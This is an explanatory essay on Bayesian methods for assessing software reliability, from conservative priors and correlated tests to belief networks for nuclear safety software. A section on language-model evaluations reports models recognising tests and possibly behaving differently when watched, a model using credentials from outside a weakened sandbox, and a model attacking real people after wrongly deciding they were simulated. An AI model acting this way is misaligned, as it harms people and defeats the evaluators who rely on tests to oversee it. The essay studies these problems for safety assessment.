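A claim of fault-freeness also holds in any setting that presents the same range of demands and requires the same responses, whereas a failure probability changes with the operational profile. This makes fault-freeness an attractive claim for aircraft. Regulations require that catastrophic failures not be expected during the life of an aircraft type, which can mean 100 million to a billion flights, but there are perhaps 1,000 test flights before certification. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software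 Fault-Freeness*, argue that belief in fault-freeness supplies the confidence that so few test flights can't. Certifiers initially need confidence only in the first few months of a small fleet. If those months pass without failure, they become evidence for the next few months of a larger fleet.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, express the gain in test hours. They suggest that if assessors are 95% confident that a system has no critical faults, n test hours without failure make another 10 × n likely, whereas a flat prior gives only an even chance of another n. The chance of those 10 × n hours being failure-free is at least 96% under Strigini and Povyakalo's formula. Nearly all of that comes from the initial 95% confidence, so Bloomfield and Rushby insist that assessors must justify it.

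It is hard to justify a belief that a product is fault-free. A company might point to earlier products made in the same way that never failed, or to verification methods that usually catch almost every fault. But a long clean history does not prove that a past product was fault-free, and nobody knows for certain how many faults a verification method missed. Strigini and Povyakalo suggest replacing the belief in zero with a belief in an extremely small failure probability, which they call "quasi-fault-freeness". This brings back a floor, though perhaps one too low to matter. Rushby and colleagues proposed checking whether certifiers can judge fault-freeness at all. They would ask certifiers how many of 100 systems that met a given group of requirements might ever fail because of the flaws those requirements target, and also look at how many such systems had run without failing.

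One observed failure invalidates the argument, because the probability that the system is fault-free drops to zero. The expert has said nothing about how often a faulty system might fail, so the worst case is then a system that nearly always fails. Strigini and Povyakalo regard this fragility as an advantage. When a product thought to be free of design faults fails, engineers normally either withdraw it and repair the fault, which creates a new product that needs a new prior, or show that the failure had another cause or that the fault is tolerable.

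### Whether anyone can believe this of a neural network

Unlike a simple program that a designer can prove correct, a neural network has no full specification to check it against, because it learns its task from examples. Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020), in *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks*, looked for a substitute for fault-freeness in networks that classify images. They divide such a network's error rate into three parts:

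- The Bayes error is the part that no classifier could avoid, for instance because people label the same image differently.
- The approximation error is the gap between the best possible classifier and the best network with the chosen architecture.
- The estimation error is the gap between that best network and the one that training actually produced.

Zhao and colleagues propose that developers should aim for a "possible perfect" network, in which the approximation and estimation errors are both zero. An assessor could then state a probability that the developers had succeeded. Even if they had, the network would still make errors at the Bayes error rate, which may be well above zero. The evidence that they could succeed is also thin. Zhao and colleagues cite research on training methods that find a global optimum, but a network can be optimal on its training data and still make avoidable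 mistakes on the inputs it receives in use.

They also suggest obtaining an ordinary bound from robustness verification, which proves that small changes to an input do not change the network's answer. In their simplified example, the inputs lie along a line. A verification tool proves that the answer is constant within a certain distance of each known input, and these stretches cover all but a fraction ε of the line. If real inputs are equally likely to fall anywhere on the line, and every input in a stretch has the same correct label as the known one, the failure probability is at most ε. The assessor then states her confidence that the tool and these assumptions are sound. CBI needs only this confidence and ε, although the confidence is again a matter of judgement. Real images vary in thousands of dimensions instead of one, so covering most of the possibilities is far harder.

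Bloomfield and Rushby are more doubtful. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024), they describe a tradition in which assurance requires near-complete understanding of how critical components behave, which the tradition considers infeasible for machine learning. Fault-freeness is even less plausible for a language model that samples its words at random, since it gives at least a tiny probability to almost any sequence of words, including harmful ones. An assessor of such a model can state a bound on its failure probability, but then she again can never claim a probability lower than the lowest she was willing to name in advance.

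It may be more realistic to believe that a simpler system guarding the network is perfect. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* describes a system with one complex channel that does the work and one very simple channel that can bring the system to a safe state. If the complex channel fails dangerously once in 1,000 demands and there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the simple one is imperfect, together they contribute one in a million to the chance of a dangerous failure on each demand. Adding 1 in 100,000 for a mistake that affects both channels, such as a misunderstood requirement, gives about 1.1 in 100,000. The calculation assumes that the system always recognises when the complex channel has failed, which is easier when checking a reactor's temperature than when checking a chatbot's advice.

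### Stating more than one belief

An expert may be able to defend more than one or two beliefs. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) solves the problem for any number of beliefs. The expert divides the range from 0 to 1 into intervals and gives each a probability. The claim is the chance that the next m uses all succeed, given the successes and failures so far.

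In the worst prior, each interval's probability sits on a single point, so the search covers one number per interval instead of every possible curve. If the tests showed no failures, putting probability at one critical failure probability worsens the result most. Intervals below this critical value have their probability at their upper ends, intervals above it have theirs at their lower ends, and the interval that contains it has its probability at the critical value itself. The z of Bishop and colleagues is this critical value for two intervals and one future use.

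Salako and Muhammad used the solution to measure how much information a complete prior curve adds. They took Littlewood and Wright's claim of an 82% chance of no failures in the next 1,000 runs, which needs 4,602 clean runs under a uniform prior. If the assessor keeps only the probabilities that prior gives to failure rates below 1 in a million, between 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000, and above 1 in 10,000, the same claim needs 51,882 clean runs. More than nine-tenths of those runs make up for information that came only from the shape of the curve. With one failure the claim needs 56,634 runs in total, and with two it needs 81,955, each between five and six times as many as under the uniform prior.

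Failures can also make a reliability claim impossible to support. Suppose an expert says only that she is 99% confident of a failure probability below 0.0005, and the system then fails once in a million runs. Her statement allows a prior that puts the whole 99% on perfect software, which the failure rules out. The remaining 1% could be on software that almost always fails, so the worst-case chance of any future clean run is zero, whatever the number of successes. Salako and Muhammad reject the complaint that this is too conservative, because nothing she said excludes such a prior. She can prevent this result by also stating that the software is probably very reliable but not perfect, which requires dividing the possible failure probabilities into at least three intervals. Even then, her confidence can recover from a failure only if the upper end of the middle interval is low enough, which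 for the 82% claim above means no higher than about 1 in 5,100.

### Conservative about one claim at a time

A worst prior is worst only for a particular claim and a particular test result. For the expert with 99% confidence in a bound of 0.0005 and 1,000 clean runs, the prior that gives the highest chance of failure on the next use puts the remaining 1% of its probability at about 0.0015. That prior would raise her confidence in the bound to 99.6%. This is optimistic, because if the 1% lies just above 0.0005 instead, the clean runs barely distinguish it from the rest and her confidence stays at 99%.

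The same mistake is possible with fault-freeness. For the expert who gave it a 50% chance, the prior that is worst for the next use raises that chance to about 62% after 1,000 clean runs. Bishop and colleagues described such figures as conservative, but Strigini and Povyakalo later warned against treating them that way. If the expert's remaining 50% lies almost entirely on failure probabilities just above zero, the clean runs are almost no evidence about whether faults exist, and the chance of fault-freeness rises only to 50.2%.

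The worst prior also depends on the test result, because a prior that looks pessimistic before testing, such as the even spread, can be too optimistic after failure-free runs. Assessors therefore have to choose the claim first and then find the worst prior for it. Researchers did this for a credible bound when they applied CBI to road tests of driverless cars.

Salako and Muhammad summarise this by calling CBI's conservatism relative, not absolute. That conservatism also depends on the likelihood, which assumes independent runs in all these calculations. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends CBI to dependent runs, and Salako and Muhammad report that even small departures from independence can matter a great deal.

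### Reporting the whole range

CBI belongs to an older family of methods that work with many priors at once. *Robust Bayesian analysis* finds the highest and lowest answers that a collection of priors allows, and the gap between them measures how much the choice of prior matters. In *imprecise probability*, a range is itself a proper statement of belief, so someone might give an event a probability of "between 0.2 and 0.4" without having a single figure in mind.

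For the expert with 99% confidence in the bound of 0.0005, the range after 1,000 clean runs is 0 to 0.000504. The lower end comes from a prior that puts 99% on perfect software and 1% on software that always fails, since one clean run rules out the latter. A robust Bayesian would report the whole range, up to about 1 in 2,000. CBI gives only the upper end, because someone deciding whether to accept a safety system mainly wants to know whether the worst case is tolerable. Salako and Muhammad relate this to a decision rule called Γ-maximin, which compares actions by their worst expected outcome over the credal set.

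Reporting both ends is more informative when rejecting a system also has a downside, for example if the system would replace something more dangerous. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) applies imprecise priors to language models and warns that priors may substantially influence the results when data are limited.

### Priors that nobody believes

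No expert thinks that a system's failure probability is either exactly 0.0005 or exactly 0.0015, so critics can reasonably ask why a decision should depend on a prior that the person making it would reject. Salako and Muhammad reply that the worst prior is not meant to describe the expert's beliefs. The constraints do that, and the worst prior only shows how bad things could be without contradicting them. An expert who finds it absurd presumably has a reason, which she can add as a further constraint. As the constraints become more detailed, the CBI result approaches the one that an ordinary complete prior would give.

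This is a good defence of the result as a bound, but it does not make the bound a good estimate. Testing a system 51,882 times instead of 4,602 may delay a useful system or make its approval impossible, and Strigini and Povyakalo accept that deliberate pessimism can make a prediction useless. They recommend using a complete prior where there are strong reasons for it, and giving the worst case alongside to show how much the result depends on that prior. In the example with 300 clean runs, the chance of a failure in the next 300 was 0.17% with the even spread and 17% in the worst case. An assessor who reports the lower figure should be able to explain what she knows about faulty software that justifies a figure 100 times lower.

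CBI also treats the expert's numbers as exact, although people are often overconfident. If she says 99% when only 90% is justified, the worst case in the table after 50 clean runs is 0.000573 when it should be 0.001278, but after 1,000 runs the difference is only 7%. Overstating the chance of fault-freeness causes a more lasting error. If she puts that chance at 90% when she should have said 50%, the worst case after 1,000 clean runs is 0.000032, about a sixth of what it should be.

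## When evaluation runs are not fair, independent trials

Conservative Bayesian inference protects an assessor from a badly chosen prior, but not from a wrong likelihood. The usual likelihood for n clean runs, (1−p)ⁿ, assumes that the runs are independent, the grader detects every failure, the tests resemble real use, and the model behaves in tests as it does elsewhere. All four assumptions can fail in a language-model evaluation. Under a uniform prior, 300 clean runs gave a 95% credible bound of about 1%, and each failed assumption can raise that bound or make it meaningless.

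### Correlated runs

Suppose the 300 runs consist of 30 scenarios, each repeated ten times. A model that handles a scenario safely once will probably do so again, so the tenth repeat reveals less than the first. Survey statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of runs by the *design effect*,

1 + (m−1) × ρ

where m is the number of runs per scenario and ρ is the correlation between two runs of the same scenario. With m = 10 and ρ = 0.5 the design effect is 5.5, so the 300 runs are worth roughly 55 independent ones and the bound rises from about 1% to about 5%. More repeats barely help. Running each scenario 1,000 times would still be worth only about 60 independent runs, whereas 300 unrelated scenarios, run once each, would be worth the full 300.

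The design effect was made for averages, and it is only a rule of thumb for a record with no failures. Even with the correlation fixed at 0.5, the 300 runs can be equivalent to anywhere from about 60 to about 165 independent runs. The low figure applies if a few bad scenarios fail about half the time, because the first few repeats would usually expose them and the rest add almost nothing. The high figure applies if a few scenarios fail every time and all the others have the same small chance of failing, because every repeat is then a new test for these occasional failures. The assessor can't tell from a clean record which case applies, or even estimate the correlation ρ, since every run gave the same result, so ρ has to come from similar tests or from judgement.

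Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, asked what an assessor should conclude if she thinks the runs are probably independent but isn't certain. They use a model by the statistician Klotz with two unknowns. One is the failure probability x, and the other is λ, the chance that a failure is followed by another failure. If λ equals x, the runs are independent, and if λ is larger, failures come in clusters. The probability of n clean runs is

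(1−x) × [1 − (1−λ)x/(1−x)]ⁿ⁻¹

The expert in the earlier example was 80% sure that her model failed once in 10,000 uses rather than once in 100, and 300 clean independent runs made her 99% sure. If λ is 0.5, a model that fails once in 100 uses passes all 300 runs with probability 0.22 instead of 0.049, so the likelihood ratio falls from about 20 to 4.5 and she ends up 95% sure. If λ is 1, that model passes with probability 0.99 however long the test, because a system that starts with a success never fails. Only the first run provides evidence, so the likelihood ratio is 1.01 and she stays at 80%.

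Salako and Zhao then apply the conservative method to doubt about independence. The assessor states a small probability, such as 5%, that the runs are positively correlated, and the calculation assigns that 5% in the way that most lowers confidence in her claim. At first her confidence is almost the same as under independence. As clean runs accumulate, it grows more slowly, peaks and then falls towards zero.

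Their follow-up, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, has an example that shows the size of the effect. An assessor is 75% confident that a system fails at most once in 100,000 demands, and wants to claim that it fails at most once in 10,000. In a second example she is instead 70% confident that the system has no faults at all. With the doubt about independence set at 5%, the worst-case confidence in the claim works out as follows:

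| Clean runs | No doubt about independence | 5% doubt | 5% doubt, but 70% chance of no faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 75% | 70% |
| 10,000 | 88% | 85% | 83% |
| 35,000 | 99% | 90% | 92% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 85% | 93% |
| 300,000 | over 99.9% | 43% | 93% |

Bayes' rule requires good results to lower her confidence here, perverse as that seems. A system that fails once in 100,000 demands has only a 5% chance of passing 300,000 independent ones. A system that fails once in 10,000 has a 99.99% chance of passing them all if the results are perfectly correlated, so a very long clean record favours the less reliable system with correlated results. Fault-free software would also pass every time, which is why confidence in the last column does not fall. It stops at 93% because further clean runs can't distinguish fault-free software from faulty software whose test results are perfectly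 correlated.

Salako and Zhao give two ordinary ways perfect correlation could arise, with a bad system passing every time: the tests may be too easy, or the check that should detect failures may be faulty. An isolated failure followed by a success rules out perfect correlation, and the follow-up paper finds that a record with some failures can eventually support more confidence than a spotless one. An assessor can also prevent the decline in confidence by justifying a stronger belief. In the 75% example, if she can rule out any λ above 0.9, her worst-case confidence levels off at about 94%. Allowing for the possibility that a failure makes the next one less likely had no visible effect on the results for clean records.

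Klotz's model links each run only to the one before and keeps the correlation constant, so it can't represent a software update or stressful conditions that return at certain times of year.

### A grader that misses failures

A grader, either a person or a program, decides whether each answer was a failure. If the grader catches a fraction s of failures, each run produces a recorded failure with probability s × p, so 300 clean results bound s × p instead of p. A grader that catches half of all failures doubles the bound on p, from 0.99% to 1.98%. One that catches a tenth raises it to about 10%.

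This correction assumes that the grader is equally likely to catch every failure. But a grader may catch all the obvious failures and none of the subtle ones, such as a fluent answer with a dangerous error. The clean record is then good evidence about obvious failures but no evidence about subtle ones.

Evaluators can estimate s by giving the grader known failures. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) did something similar with an automated monitor that looks for models cheating on its tests. It ran the monitor on cheating examples that people had identified by hand, estimated how many it missed, and treats its published counts as lower bounds. If a grader caught 45 of 50 known failures and the assessor had started with a uniform prior for s, the bound on p after 300 clean runs would be about 1.1%, only slightly higher than with a perfect grader. However, people can only supply failures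 they recognise, and those may be easier to catch than the rest.

### Tests that do not match real use

Suppose a test departs from the operational profile. Long conversations with a distressed user make up a tenth of real use but only three of the 300 runs, and the other 297 are ordinary requests. All 300 are clean. An assessor who pools them under a uniform prior gets a mean failure probability of 0.33%. If she gives each kind of use its own uniform prior, the mean is 1/299 for ordinary requests and 1/5 for the conversations, and the average weighted by real use is 2.3%. Almost all of the 2.3% comes from the prior for the conversations, because three runs did little to change it. A colleague with a more favourable prior for the conversations would reach a much lower figure from the same tests.

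People who are looking for failures cause a larger mismatch. If they account for 1% of uses and succeed half the time, they add half a percentage point to the failure probability, or one failure in 200 uses. No number of failure-free runs on ordinary requests would reveal this. These people also choose each attempt based on the last and can repeat whatever works, so their attempts are not random draws from a fixed profile. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, someone who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. For such users, the probability of success within a given amount of effort is more useful than the number of failures per use, and it needs separate tests and a separate prior.

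Developers can make tests more like ordinary use by drawing on records of it. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes taking real conversations, removing identifying details, and asking different models to continue them from the same point. When a task involves software tools, a second model simulates the tools' responses. OpenAI warns that inconsistencies in these responses can reveal that the situation is artificial, which can influence how the model being tested behaves.

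### Evaluation awareness

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is being tested, or may be. It matters because passing a test is evidence of safety only to the extent that an unsafe model would have failed it.

Take an assessor who gives a 10% probability to a model being unsafe and assumes that a safe model always passes. If an unsafe model would pass 10% of the time, a clean result lowers her 10% to 1.1%:

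(0.1 × 0.1) / (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 1) = 0.011

If an unsafe model would pass 90% of the time because it usually detects the test and behaves well, the same result lowers her probability that the model is unsafe only from 10% to 9.1%. The likelihood ratio is now 1.1 instead of 10.

Repeating the test may not help. If an unsafe model had a 90% chance of passing each of ten independent tests, passing all ten would cut the probability that the model is unsafe from 10% to 3.7%. But a model that recognises one test will probably recognise similar ones, so its results are correlated, and ten passes may provide little more evidence than one.

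Recent models often suspect that they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Alignment evaluations test whether a model behaves as its developers intend. OpenAI also found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than its predecessor, as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

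An assessor can't put the 96% directly into Bayes' rule, because a model may consider the possibility of a test and then do exactly what it would have done anyway. Anthropic has a measure that comes closer to the likelihood. Its investigators use tools that read a model's internal states, and a judge then scores whether awareness of a test is connected to a concrete choice the model made. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that the judge found such a connection in 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how far awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. An assessor needs that estimate to work out how likely an unsafe model is to pass.

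Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic accepts that the model's more frequent suspicion of being tested makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict. The company still rated the risk of unsafe behaviour in high-stakes situations as low. It also draws on monitoring during training, reviews of transcripts from internal use, external testing and research into the model's inner workings.

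Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, gives four supports for the claim that its models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. One is the alignment assessment. The other three, which do not depend on alignment tests, are experience with earlier models, experience with training processes designed to be adversarial, and the particular way the company trained these models. In Bayesian terms, these three are mostly reasons for a favourable prior. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by thezvi, recounts that when Anthropic updated the argument for Mythos 5.2, it found that the model's greater capabilities had weakened the support from testing, but held that the conclusion was overdetermined. That may be right, but the conclusion depends more on the prior when the tests can show less.

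Researchers have less evidence on whether awareness of being tested changes models' behaviour than on how common it is. In one Anthropic test, models worked in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain them. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, and Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1%. Either better training or better recognition of tests could explain such a fall. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic have already disagreed about which explanation applies to models newer than Mythos 5. AISI was similarly careful about two earlier models, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, which did not spontaneously try to sabotage safety research in its tests. It could not rule out that awareness had affected the result.

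OpenAI compared tests directly with real use. Unexpectedly, models that often reason about how they are being evaluated respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, so the tests made them look worse than they were. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use. OpenAI's experiments suggest that part of the gap depends on the purpose a model infers for the test.

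An assessor therefore can't assume that a safe model always passes. If awareness of being tested led safe models to pass 80% of the time and unsafe ones 90%, a pass would raise the probability that the model is unsafe from 10% to 11%.

Awareness also makes a bad result harder to interpret, since a model might misbehave only because it thinks nobody real is involved. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied an AISI evaluation in which Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had no part in the test. When they recreated the situation in simulation, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said attacking would harm real people. They recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's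 reasoning mentions a simulation. A model that wrongly decides a situation is unreal can make the same mistake in real use.

All these measurements may understate awareness, a possibility Anthropic lists among the limitations of its risk report. Evaluators also rely partly on what a model writes while reasoning. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

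### Putting a prior on the assumptions

An assessor who doubts an assumption can treat it as another unknown quantity. Salako and Zhao recommend replacing the doubtful model with a slightly more general one that includes it as a special case, as Klotz's model does with independent runs. The assessor then states a prior for the new quantity and checks whether her claim still holds. If the result barely changes, the assumption was harmless.

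Even a crude version of this shows that clean runs can raise confidence only so far. Let d be the probability that the test would have come out clean however bad the system was, because the scenarios were easy, the grader was broken or the model recognised the test. A flawed system then passes with a probability of at least d, so a clean record favours a sound system by at most 1/d to 1. If d is 5%, the limit is 20 to 1, and an assessor who starts at even odds can't get beyond about 95% confidence that the system is sound, however many clean runs she sees. To reach 99%, she would need to be about 99% sure that the test could have exposed a flawed system.

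The drawback is that the result depends on one more prior, and clean runs may provide almost no information about it. If an assessor knows nothing about her grader and gives s a uniform prior from 0 to 1, her 95% bound on the failure probability after 300 clean runs is 73%, compared with 1% for a perfect grader. Three million clean runs would lower it only to about 46%, because a clean record is as likely from a grader that catches almost nothing as from a safe model. Anyone who doubts Klotz's model can also generalise it, as Salako and Zhao suggest, but there is no natural place to stop, and each generalisation requires experts to state beliefs about quantities further from their experience.

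Testing the assumption in a separate experiment can lower the bound much more than extra runs can. Testing the grader on the 50 known failures lowers it from 73% to about 1.1%. For evaluation awareness, the equivalent would be to give the evaluation to models known to be unsafe and count how many pass. Someone would still have to judge whether a model made unsafe on purpose recognises and responds to tests in the same way as one that became unsafe by accident.

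## Belief networks for nuclear safety software

Conservative Bayesian inference requires as few beliefs as possible from an expert. Since the 1990s, nuclear engineers have also tried asking experts for many small beliefs and calculating an assessment of the software from them.

The licensing of Sizewell B shows the problem belief networks were meant to solve. Experts could not agree on a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 for the reactor's shutdown software. They had evidence about the quality of the production process, some test results and an analysis of the code, but no agreed way of combining these into one probability. Bishop and colleagues recount that a government advisory committee later set up a study group, which recommended that regulators define how much confidence a risk assessment needs. British safety policy already held that risks should be "as low as reasonably practicable",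 and the group discussed a matching principle, "as confident as reasonably practicable", which nobody had adopted by 2011.

### How a belief network works

A *Bayesian belief network* (BBN) is a graph of uncertain quantities, with arrows running from each quantity to those it influences. Each quantity has a table of its probabilities given the states of the quantities that point to it. Together the tables form the prior. When an assessor observes one quantity, they use Bayes' rule to update the probabilities of all the others.

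Take a hypothetical network with four quantities in a chain. Development quality influences the number of defects, which influences the failure probability, which influences the test result. An expert fills in the tables like this:

| Quantity | Probability |
|---|---|
| Development quality is good | 70% |
| The software has few defects | 90% if quality is good, 40% if poor |
| It fails once in 10,000 uses and not once in 100 | 95% if defects are few, 30% if many |
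| It passes 300 test runs | 97% if it fails once in 10,000 uses, 4.9% if once in 100 |

Before the test, the chance of few defects is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4, or 75%. The chance of the lower failure probability is 0.75 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.3, or 79%. If the software then passes all 300 runs, Bayes' rule raises that 79% to 99%.

The same result changes the belief about quality. Working back through the tables, software from a good process passes the test with probability 0.86 and software from a poor one with probability 0.57. The likelihood ratio is 1.53, so the chance that quality was good rises from 70% to 78%. A failed test has a larger effect:

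| Belief | Before the test | After 300 clean runs | After one or more failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality is good | 70% | 78% | 42% |
| Defects are few | 75% | 89% | 25% |
| Failure probability is 1 in 10,000 | 79% | 99% | 10% |

Evidence about quality also affects how likely the software is to have the higher failure probability. After 300 clean runs, that chance would be 3.8% if an audit had shown that quality was poor, compared with 0.7% if it had shown that quality was good.

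Four quantities with two states each have 16 combinations, so a full description of the expert's beliefs would take 15 numbers. The network needs only seven because each missing arrow represents an independence assumption. One assumption here is that development quality affects the test result only through the failure probability. An assessor who suspects that careless developers also write easy tests would have to add an arrow and more numbers.

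Networks can also represent rival explanations. *Developing a Bayesian Belief Network Model* (2018), a study for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), explains this with a textbook story about Sherlock Holmes's lawn. Holmes thinks there is a 20% chance that it rained overnight and a 10% chance that he left the sprinkler on. Finding his lawn wet raises these to 71% and 36%. He then sees that Dr Watson's lawn is wet too, and Watson has no sprinkler. Rain becomes certain, and the chance that Holmes left his sprinkler on falls back to 10%.

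### Early networks for nuclear assessors

*Bayesian Belief Network Model for the Safety Assessment of Nuclear Computer-based Systems* (Fenton, Littlewood and colleagues, 1997) describes a network built with experts who assess critical reactor software for safety authorities. These assessors read documents from every stage of a project, from the system requirements through the specifications and code to the developer's own test records. They also consider factors such as the companies' reputations and the commercial pressure on them. The network accepts whatever evidence is available, so an assessor who joins a project late can use the same network as a colleague who followed it from the start.

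The network covers only the first step, from the requirements to the specification of the computer system. Its final quantity is whether that specification is adequate, and much more would be needed to reach a failure probability. Fenton and colleagues described it as work in progress and expected a complete version to be a very large task. Some of the expertise came from real licensing cases, and for reasons of professional discretion even some of the co-authors weren't told which systems these involved. Readers can therefore see the experts' assumptions but can't check them against those cases.

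*Reliability Estimation of Safety-Critical Software-Based Systems Using Bayesian Networks* (Helminen, 2001), a report published by Finland's nuclear regulator, estimates the failure probability directly. Evidence from design, development and early testing sets the prior, and later tests and operating experience update it. Helminen's networks also combine records from identical systems that work under different operational profiles. The report gives little guidance on scoring a development process, because that requires extensive expert judgement and Helminen concentrated on test and operating data. The examples use hypothetical data.

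### When good news lowers confidence

Some safety standards recommend supporting a claim with two different arguments, in the hope that a flaw in one will not affect the other. *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims* (Littlewood and Wright, 2007) uses a six-node network to examine how much confidence the second argument adds to the claim that a system fails less than once in 1,000 demands.

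One argument is that the system has passed 4,602 test runs. This argument depends on the grader, and Littlewood and Wright assume that a faulty grader never reports a failure. The other argument is formal verification, a logical check that the program meets its specification. They assume that if the specification is wrong, every program passes this check. People who misunderstand what a system should do may get both the specification and the grader wrong, so the network links doubt about one to doubt about the other.

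In one example, the expert starts with a 20% doubt about the claim. Either argument alone reduces it to 12%, and the two together reduce it to 4.5%. Treating the arguments as independent and multiplying the two 12% doubts would have given 1.4%.

The link between the doubts can matter more than anything else in the network. In another example, the expert thinks there is a 20% chance that the specification is wrong. After 4,602 clean runs and a successful verification, her doubt about the claim is 0.022% if she is sure that the grader would still be right when the specification is wrong. If she is sure that the grader would be wrong too, her doubt is 9.8%, more than 400 times as high.

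Tests without failures can even reduce confidence. In an extreme case, an expert's confidence in the claim falls from 99.6% to 66.8% after 17,921 runs without a failure. She had expected a correctly specified system to fail about once in 2,500 runs, or about seven times in the test. A faulty grader better explains the lack of failures, so the probability that the grader is faulty rises from 0.6% to 47%. Her confidence in the claim falls because she also believes that faulty graders tend to occur with wrong specifications, and wrong specifications with unreliable systems. Salako and Zhao found a similar effect with correlated test runs, where a very long record without failures became suspicious.

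A second argument can also weaken the first. Another hypothetical expert starts at 80.0% confidence. Successful verification alone would raise this to 96.6%, and 10,006 clean runs alone would raise it to 99.96%, but both together raise it to only 96.7%. She expected verification against a correct specification to find a fault in almost any program, so when the program passes, she suspects the specification. The chance that specification and grader are both wrong rises from 0.04% after the clean runs alone to 3.7% after both, which makes the clean runs much weaker evidence.

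Littlewood and Wright doubt that real experts would hold some of these beliefs and take no position on how often such reversals happen in practice. They also show that clean tests can never reduce confidence in a claim of perfection. A perfect system is certain to pass, so the probability of perfection after a clean test is the prior probability of perfection divided by the probability of passing, which cannot be lower than the prior.

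Littlewood and Wright found the reversals by working out the network's formulas, which have 12 parameters even in the simplified case where both arguments succeed. Most users of belief networks instead enter one set of numbers into a program and read off one answer. Littlewood and Wright warn that such a user could easily trust a result that she would reject if she saw how it arose.

### The American study

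The NRC study applied a much larger network to two real systems. Researchers at Brookhaven National Laboratory and several Korean institutions divided software development into five phases: requirements, design, implementation, testing, and installation and checkout. In each phase developers introduce defects, a separate checking team finds some of them, and the rest pass to the next phase.

The number of defects introduced is the size of the software multiplied by the defects per unit of size. The unit is the *function point*, which measures a program by what it does, such as reading inputs and producing outputs, rather than by its length. The share of defects that the checkers find depends on the quality of their work and the size of the program.

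Nobody can observe the quality of development or checking directly, so the network infers it from 125 indicators. One is how well the team traced each software requirement back to a requirement for the whole system. An indicator scores "medium" if the team did everything the standards require, "high" if it did significantly more and "low" if something was missing or unsatisfactory.

The researchers consulted experts in three rounds. In the first, 13 experts reviewed the structure. Some objected that real projects go back and forth between phases, and others objected that the indicators influence one another. The researchers kept both simplifications, but they accepted a suggestion that checkers are less likely to catch defects left over from earlier phases, and gave those defects a separate detection probability. In the second round, seven experts from different organisations supplied the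 numbers for the tables, though only two answered every question. In the third, one expert for each system scored its indicators.

The researchers then updated some of the tables with data. They described the experts' combined opinion on defects per function point with a *gamma distribution*, a curve for quantities that cannot be negative. Its parameters are α and β, and its mean is α/β. Each observation adds its value to α and 1 to β, so the starting β works like the number of observations that the experts' opinion is worth.

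For the design phase at medium quality, the experts' α and β were about 0.48 and 0.25, which gives a mean of 1.9 defects per function point. Their estimates varied so widely that together they counted as a quarter of one observation. A published industry figure of 1.5, counted as one observation, lowered the mean to 1.6. Defect reports from the two trial systems, counted as one observation each, then lowered it to 0.85. The experts' estimates made up 8% of the weight in the final figure.

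The researchers chose those weights by judgement. They did not know how many projects the industry figure summarised, so they counted it as one observation. They also counted each trial system as one observation, although the two had 97 function points between them. If they had counted every function point as an observation, the final mean would have been below 0.5.

### From defects to a failure probability

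The number of defects alone isn't enough to determine how often software fails, because some defects cause failures every day and others once in a century. The researchers assumed for simplicity that the failure probability is proportional to the number of defects remaining, and they estimated the conversion factor from operating records. One of the specialists they consulted objected that this treats every defect as equally likely to cause a failure.

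The records covered five groups of digital protection systems in nuclear plants around the world, with roughly 4,500 demands and no failures. The researchers knew of one failure, in equipment that controls emergency generators at the Turkey Point plant in Florida, but left it out because nobody knew how many demands such equipment had handled. They fitted a lognormal distribution for the failure probability, with a mean of about 1 in 1,800 and a median of about 1 in 34,000. Records without failures can rule out only a high failure probability, so the lower part of the distribution depends on its assumed shape.

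They then used the network to estimate how many defects would remain in a typical protection program of 50 function points with medium scores throughout. They divided the failure probability by this number to get the conversion factor, whose 95th percentile is more than 2,000 times its 5th.

The first trial system was the Loop Operating Control System (LOCS) of a test reactor in Idaho. The second was IDiPS-RPS, a prototype of a Korean system that shuts down a reactor.

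| Estimate | LOCS | IDiPS-RPS prototype |
|---|---|---|
| Size in function points | 41 | 56 |
| Defects introduced, mean | about 120 | about 160 |
| Defects remaining, mean | 6.0 | 9.9 |
| Defects remaining, 95th percentile | 23 | 36 |
| Failure probability, median | 1 in 112,000 | 1 in 53,000 |
| Failure probability, mean | 1 in 1,660 | 1 in 1,050 |
| Failure probability, 95th percentile | 1 in 700 | 1 in 420 |

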